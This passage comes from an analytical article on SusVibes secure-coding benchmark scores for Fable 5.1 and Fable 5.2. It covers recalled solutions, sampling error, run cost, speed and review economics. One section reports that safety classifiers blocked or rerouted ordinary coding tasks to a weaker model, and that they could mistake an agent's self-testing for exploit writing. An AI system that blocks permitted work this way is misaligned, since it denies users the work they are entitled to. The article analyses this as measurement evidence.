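The top of Fable 5.2's range is implausible because it requires that only 116 tasks were left and that the model wrote working code on all of them. No earlier combination has come that close to perfect. Even with recalled solutions counted, Fable 5.1 failed to produce working code on 11 of the 179 tasks. If Fable 5.2 failed at about the same rate on the tasks it did not recall, its 116 working solutions would come from about 123 tasks. Spreading the 63 removals evenly over all 200 tasks also leaves about 123. With 123 tasks, Fable 5.2 would score roughly 54%.

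### Why a higher percentage does not prove safer code

Fable 5.2's 54% and Fable 5.1's 40% cover different tasks, which weakens the comparison. Each score leaves out the tasks whose fixes that model recalled, and this changes how hard the remaining set is.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. If a model securely solves 60% of a benchmark's 50 easier tasks and 20% of its 50 harder ones, it scores 40% without any recall. If it remembers the fixes for 30 of the harder tasks and those tasks are left out, it has 34 secure solutions on the remaining 70, or 49%. Its score rises by nine points even though the model is no better. If it had remembered the fixes for 30 of the easier tasks instead, its score would have fallen to 31%.

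It is unclear whether the tasks Fable 5.2 remembers are harder or easier than average. A model might rely on memory when it cannot work out the answer. The recalled tasks would then be harder, and 54% would be too high. But easy tasks with short, natural fixes are more likely to produce solutions that look like recall when they are not, and removing many of those would make the remaining tasks harder. How often a fix appears in training data also affects recall, and that depends more on how widely people copy the project than on how subtle the flaw was.

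Even so, the tie is some evidence of improvement. A model that recalls a fix can lose credit for a task it could have solved securely by itself. If Fable 5.2 had the same ability as Fable 5.1 but remembered more fixes, it would probably have finished with fewer than 66 secure solutions. Since it tied instead, either it did better on the tasks it did not remember, or it remembered fixes mainly for tasks it would have failed anyway.

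The second explanation is possible. Fable 5.1 has no credited secure solution on 113 tasks, and all the fixes that Fable 5.2 recalled could be for those tasks. Fable 5.1's 66 secure solutions would then all be on tasks where Fable 5.2 did not recall the fix, and Fable 5.2 would show no advantage on the tasks without recall.

But if Fable 5.1's secure solutions are spread evenly, about 21 of them are on the 56 or so scored tasks where Fable 5.2 recalled the fix. On the remaining 123, Fable 5.1 would have about 45 secure solutions against Fable 5.2's 66. This case is probably closer to the truth, since there is no particular reason why Fable 5.1 should have failed to produce a secure solution on every task where Fable 5.2 recalled the fix. Fable 5.2 is therefore probably somewhat better at writing secure code from its own reasoning. The "not more secure" in Endor Labs' title is accurate about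 the published score, but the evidence does not establish it as a claim about the model.

### Tasks that neither model recalled

A fairer test would compare the two models after excluding every task where Endor Labs confirmed recall by either one. Both percentages would then cover the same tasks, so differences in difficulty would not affect the comparison. Between 99 and 137 tasks would remain, depending on how much the two sets of recalled tasks overlap.

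Endor Labs took a similar approach with Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, warning that "a naive comparison of the raw FuncPass/SecPass numbers doesn't work". A gap in recall helped prompt that warning, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is larger.

The remaining tasks would be an imperfect sample, because they would probably include fewer of the best-known fixes and because a model can have learned about a project without reproducing any of its code. But code that neither model has memorized is more like a company's private code than the full set is, so the result would also be more useful to most buyers.

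### How much depends on the recall verdicts

Mistakes in judging recall matter more for Fable 5.2, with its 63 removals, than they did for Fable 5.1. If one confirmed case in ten was honest work, the test would have wrongly removed about six of Fable 5.2's solutions and two of Fable 5.1's. If all of those were secure solutions to scored tasks, the mistakes would have lowered Fable 5.2's SecPass by 3.4 points and Fable 5.1's by 1.1.

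Recalled fixes that Endor Labs missed would instead inflate Fable 5.2's score. If Endor Labs catches nine recalled fixes in ten, it missed about seven for Fable 5.2 and two for Fable 5.1. Most of those would pass the security tests, adding up to 3.9 points to Fable 5.2's score. A model that remembers many fixes is also likely to remember the general idea of others, which a comparison of code cannot detect. Some of the 66 secure solutions may therefore come from memory, which is the main reason to be careful about the apparent improvement.

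Part of the rise from 17 cases to 63 could come from stricter checks, if Endor Labs changed them after September without rechecking Fable 5.1. But Fable 5's count rose only from 38 to 40 after an earlier change, when Endor Labs started to examine every edit instead of only the finished solution. A change in method would have to be far more drastic to account for 46 extra cases, so most of the increase probably comes from the model.

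The increase does not show whether Fable 5.2 needed to remember those fixes. Fable 5.1 produced working code on 156 tasks with little confirmed recall. Fable 5.2 may well have been able to solve many of the same tasks by reasoning, and used remembered answers because they were available.

### Sampling error

The scores would also be uncertain if every recall verdict were correct, because 179 tasks are a small sample of all the security problems an agent might meet. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that the agent would get on a very large number of similar tasks. For a SecPass of 36.9% it is:

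√(0.369 × 0.631 / 179) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so Fable 5.2's SecPass on such tasks in general could plausibly be between 30% and 44%.

This is more than the two to three points that Compagna advises allowing, because that advice is based on repeated runs, which show only how much a score changes when the same agent repeats the same tasks. The standard error also covers the choice of tasks, which matters for predicting how the agent will do on other code. The real error may be slightly larger than 3.6 points, because the 179 tasks come from only 101 projects and tasks from the same project are not fully independent.

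If the two Fable scores are treated as separate samples, the difference between them has a standard error of 5.1 points. A measured difference of zero is therefore compatible with a real advantage of ten points for either model. GPT-6 Astra produced five fewer secure solutions, but it could easily be as good as both.

The recalculated percentages are no more precise. At 48%, the low end of Fable 5.2's range, its lead over Fable 5.1 is about eight points with a standard error of nearly six, so chance alone could produce it. At 54%, the lead is about 14 points, which chance would seldom produce. But greater precision would not solve the problem that the remaining tasks are different.

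Endor Labs could do better with data it already has. Both models attempted the same tasks, so it can pair their results and look only at the tasks where they differ. A task that both solved securely, or neither did, does not help to tell them apart. Let b be the number of tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely and c the number that only Fable 5.2 did. Both models have 66 secure solutions, so b and c must be equal, and the standard error of the difference is:

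√(b + c) / 179

The more often the two models agree, the more precise the comparison becomes. These three cases are hypothetical:

| Tasks both solved securely | Tasks only one solved securely | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 84 | 5.1 points |
| 51 | 30 | 3.1 points |
| 60 | 12 | 1.9 points |

The first row is roughly what would happen if the two models succeeded on tasks independently of each other. Real models' results match more often than that, because some flaws are easier to avoid than others.

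Paired results would also show how recall contributed to the tie. Suppose each model securely solved 30 tasks that the other did not. Fable 5.2 might have recalled the fix on 20 of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved, and Fable 5.1 might have recalled it on five of those that only Fable 5.2 solved. Without those 25 tasks, the split would change from 30–30 to 25–10 in favour of Fable 5.2. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The published scores would be the same whether or not something like this had happened.

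### Did Anthropic's safeguards pass tasks to another model?

If Fable 5.2's safeguards passed any requests to Opus 4.8 during the run, part of the score came from a weaker model. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored 14.5% on SecPass in Endor Labs' June listing.

Other testers also had Fable 5 tasks switched to Opus 4.8. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code switched models automatically and recorded the change in a separate log event, so anyone reading only the model's answers would miss it. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable outcomes, the safeguards affected about 35%. Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 took over, although the second group may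 also have been harder.

Endor Labs' own tasks seem to have caused less trouble. In June, one of Endor Labs' main findings on Fable 5 in Claude Code was that guardrails caused no friction. This is the most relevant evidence because the tasks and harness were the same, and Anthropic has since made the safeguards more selective. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the launch of Fable 5.1, reports that Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Anthropic also began to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still sent requests about exploits to Opus 4.8.

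Independent testing of Fable 5.1 supports this. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested the model on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and they remarked that "it does security work now". Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked even fewer requests in early tests.

An ordinary request can still trigger the safeguards. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, and paddo points out that none involves cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same underlying model. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards intervened.

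SusVibes tasks are closer to what the safeguards screen for, since many involve logins, encryption or untrusted input. A careful agent might also write a small attack to test its own code, such as a disguised script tag for html-sanitizer, and a classifier could mistake that for exploit writing. The safeguards would then interrupt the agent while it was checking for the flaw.

The effect on the score would still be modest at the rates that seem likely. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 8% of the scored tasks, or about 14, as on the Artificial Analysis index, the run would have lost about three secure solutions at Opus 4.8's usual success rate, or just under two points. At 35% of tasks, the loss would be about eight points, but a rate that high would be hard to reconcile with the June finding. In either case, a switch to a weaker model would make Fable 5.2 look worse at security than it is.

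Endor Labs could settle the question by counting the switches in the session logs. Running the test with Mythos 5.2, which lacks Fable's strict safeguards, would also help. Any gap between the two models' scores larger than normal variation would measure how much the safeguards lower Fable's score.

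## November 2026: why the run was cheaper and faster

The run with Fable 5.2 cost 72% less than the run with Fable 5.1, and the median task took 1.9 minutes instead of 7.2. Lower prices and faster output explain only a small part of either change. The agent must also have done much less work, by a rough estimate a third as much.

### Lower prices and fewer tokens

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) also lists the prices for storing text for reuse and for rereading it, which fell by 20% too. The cut therefore lowers any bill by 20%, whatever the mix of reading and writing.

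The new run cost 28% as much as the old one, and the price cut alone would have brought it to 80%. The rest must come from lower token use:

0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35

Valued at constant prices, the agent therefore used about 65% fewer tokens.

The September run with Fable 5.1 cost $672 for 200 tasks. If the published 72% cost reduction is relative to that run, the new run cost about $188, or 94 cents per task. The price cut would account for $134 of the saving and lower token use for the other $350. The dollar amounts for Fable 5.2 are estimates based on the published percentage.

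Claude Code calculates the costs by applying a built-in price list to the tokens it counts, and that list can be wrong. Compagna notes that Claude Code priced Fable 5 below Fable 5.1, although Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the same base price for both. Claude Code recorded about $417 for the Fable 5 run, but the run's 437 million reread tokens alone would have cost about $437 at the $1 per million that Anthropic then charged for rereading. A similar error for Fable 5.2 would distort the 72% figure.

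### How an agent's costs build up

Each time the agent uses a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test, the harness sends the model the whole session so far along with the new result. If a session starts with c tokens and each turn adds a more, then over n turns the model reads this many tokens:

n × c + a × n(n − 1) / 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of turns, so a session twice as long can need almost four times as much reading. To make this affordable, Anthropic stores text the model has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread it, a fortieth of the normal input price.

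In the September runs, Opus 5 averaged 75 tool calls per task and Fable 5.1 averaged 42. Opus 5 made about 1.8 times as many calls but reread four times as many tokens. A few very long sessions probably added to the difference, since Opus 5's longest had 521 calls and Fable 5.1's had 153.

Haynes concludes that the number of turns is the main driver of cost, and that agents spend almost all their money on rereading. This is roughly right for Opus 5. Its rereading price was $0.50 per million tokens, judging by a comparison in *IT Trends & Tips for Users*, which makes rereading about $674 of its $1,116 bill. But Anthropic had cut the price of rereading by 75% for Fable 5.1, and that model's bill looks quite different:

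| Part of Fable 5.1's run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model wrote | 6.24 million | $50 | $312 |
| Rereading | 334 million | $0.25 | $84 |
| New input and storing it | Not published | $10–20 | $276 (the remainder) |

Little of the $312 went to finished code. The model wrote about 31,000 tokens per task, far more than a patch of about 190 lines needs, and most of that was probably reasoning and tool calls.

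Rereading made up only an eighth of the bill, so Fable 5.2 cannot have saved 65% by rereading less. At constant prices, the combined cost of writing and taking in new material must have fallen by at least 60%, so the agent did much less of one or both. Fewer turns would reduce both, because the model writes something on every turn and usually gets a new result back.

Most of GPT-6 Astra's timed-out attempts in Codex still produced working code, so Haynes is too harsh on it in counting timeouts as wasted money.

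### Where the time went

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. At best, that would cut a 7.2-minute task to about 5.5 minutes. Reaching 1.9 minutes requires a further 66% reduction, almost the same as the estimated drop in token use.

The close match is partly luck, because the cost covers all the tasks while the time is for the median task. Some of that time is also spent running tests, which a faster model does not speed up. Still, the time does not depend on Claude Code's price list, so it is separate evidence that the agent did less work.

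The model's output speed also limits how much it could have written. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 103 tokens per second. At that rate, an agent writing nonstop for 1.9 minutes would produce about 12,000 tokens, well under half of Fable 5.1's average per task.

Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which generates output up to 2.5 times faster at double the price. Fast mode could explain much of the shorter time but would make the low cost harder to explain, because token use would have had to fall by more than 80% for the run to cost 72% less.

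### Did recall make the agent faster?

Recall probably contributed to the speed. A model that remembers a fix can skip much of the reading and testing it would otherwise need, and Fable 5.2 had far more confirmed recall than Fable 5.1. But recall cannot explain the whole change if the recalled tasks were of ordinary length.

Even if the 63 tasks with removed solutions had cost nothing, the other 137 would have averaged about $1.37 each, based on the estimated total of $188. Fable 5.1 averaged $3.36 per task, or $2.69 at the new prices, so the agent would still have used about half as many tokens per task on those without confirmed recall.

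The same extreme assumption does not explain the median time either. If 63 of the 200 tasks took no time, the median task would be about the 37th fastest of the other 137. Fable 5.1's times had a median of 7.2 minutes and a mean of 9.5. If they followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for task times, a task at that position would have taken about 4.6 minutes. Generating output 30% faster would cut that to about 3.5 minutes, still nearly twice the reported 1.9.

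Earlier models show no clear link between recall and speed. Fable 5 had 40 confirmed cases of recall and a median time of 6.9 minutes, while Fable 5.1 had 17 and a median of 7.2 minutes. Opus 5 had 38 and was the slowest, with a median of 9.8 minutes. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect within a single run.

If the model recalled anything that the checks missed, that could have saved more time. General familiarity with the projects could also have helped, as it did in the SWE-bench experiment, where it shortened the search for the right code.

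Endor Labs could test the explanation by publishing times, turns and token counts separately for tasks with and without confirmed recall. The tasks a model remembers may be short ones for any model, so comparing averages for the two groups would not be enough. It would be better to divide Fable 5.2's time on each task by Fable 5.1's time on it. If recall made the agent faster, the ratio should be much lower on the recalled tasks.

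The agent may also have stopped too early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on turns that end before the work is done. In a test with one attempt per task, stopping early would often leave broken code. But if recalled solutions counted, Fable 5.2 would probably have working code on about nine tasks in ten, so this cannot have happened often. Fable 5.2 may instead need fewer steps to do the same work, and a newer version of Claude Code could have helped.

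### Effort settings and longer runs elsewhere

Other tests of Fable 5.2 took far longer and cost far more. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, the model averaged 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task, about 28 times the estimated cost of an Endor Labs task.

Part of the difference comes from the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it responds. Anthropic warns that higher effort takes longer and uses more tokens. Artificial Analysis used "max", the highest level. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at "high" effort and $44.70 at max, according to Franzen. *Claude Fable 5.2: Pricing, Benchmarks and Mythos Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists a lower score at max (45.7%) than at "xhigh" (49.1%), the level between high and max, which cost $14.19 per task.

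If effort affected cost as much on the Intelligence Index as on FrontierCode, an index task would cost about $4 at high effort. That is still four times the estimate for Endor Labs' tasks, but the index also includes long assignments in scientific research and office work.

High effort is a reasonable guess for the Endor Labs run. claudefa.st's *model vs effort*, a guide written before Fable 5.2 came out, lists high as Claude Code's default for every model that has the setting except Opus 4.7. If the new run used the same level as the earlier Fable run, the saving came from the model or the harness. If it used a lower level, some of the saving came from the setting, and the model might write more secure code at a higher one. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* lists skipped files and unrun tests as signs of too little effort. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est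 toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model less effective at medium and low effort.

A lower price does not guarantee a cheaper run. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that Fable 5.1, at release, cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at max effort, despite the 75% cut in the price of rereading. Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. The saving with Fable 5.2 on Endor Labs' tasks may therefore not carry over to harder work or higher effort.

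### Cost per secure solution and the cost of review

With 66 secure solutions, the estimated $188 comes to $2.85 for each, compared with about $10 for Fable 5.1 and $19 for Opus 5. But a company could not tell which solutions were secure without reviewing every one that passes the functional tests. Haynes assumes half an hour for each at $100 an hour, or $50 per patch. The table applies this assumption to both runs:

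| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating all solutions | $672 | $188 |
| Working solutions that count | 156 | 116 |
| Cost of reviewing them | $7,800 | $5,800 |
| Review time per patch at which the two costs are equal | 2.6 minutes | 1 minute |

The lower review cost for Fable 5.2 is misleading. Endor Labs removed recalled solutions from the score, but a company would still have to review that code. Including the recalled solutions would raise the total to roughly 160 to 171 working solutions and the review cost to between $8,000 and $8,600.

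Haynes did not measure the half hour, but review costs more than generation unless a reviewer can check a patch in a minute or two, which is unrealistic for nearly 200 lines of unfamiliar code. By these figures, generating and reviewing Fable 5.1's solutions cost $8,472 in total, so saving $484 on generation would reduce that by only 6%.

Review time would vary a lot from patch to patch. Every SusVibes task contains a known security trap, whereas many ordinary changes, such as rewording a message, carry little risk and need only a quick look. Other patches, such as the one for the Vyper compiler, could take much longer than half an hour. A reviewer could spend the full half hour on such a patch and still miss the flaw, so a $50 review may not produce a correct verdict.

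Many companies also review code written by people, so not all of the $7,800 is an extra cost of using an agent. To judge whether the agent saves money, a company would have to compare the full cost of both approaches, including the hours a programmer would spend writing each feature, which Haynes's calculation leaves out.

Haynes further claims that the economics of review get worse as models improve. Review does become a larger share of the total when generation gets cheaper, and a team that generates more patches will have more to review. But the review cost for each secure solution depends on the secure share:

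Review cost per secure solution = $50 / secure share

Review costs $118 per secure solution at Fable 5.1's secure share of 42%, and would cost $88 at Fable 5.2's published share of 57%. A model that writes secure code more often therefore lowers the review cost of each secure solution, even if reviewers work no faster.

Automated review, which Endor Labs sells, could lower the cost further. The company's post *The Token Economics of Using AI Coding Agents for Security Tasks* disputes that companies save money by building their own security tools. Whether buying an automated reviewer pays off depends on how many flaws it misses and how many false alarms people have to check. A trial on these patches could measure both, as well as human review time, because the hidden security tests already show which patches contain the known flaw.
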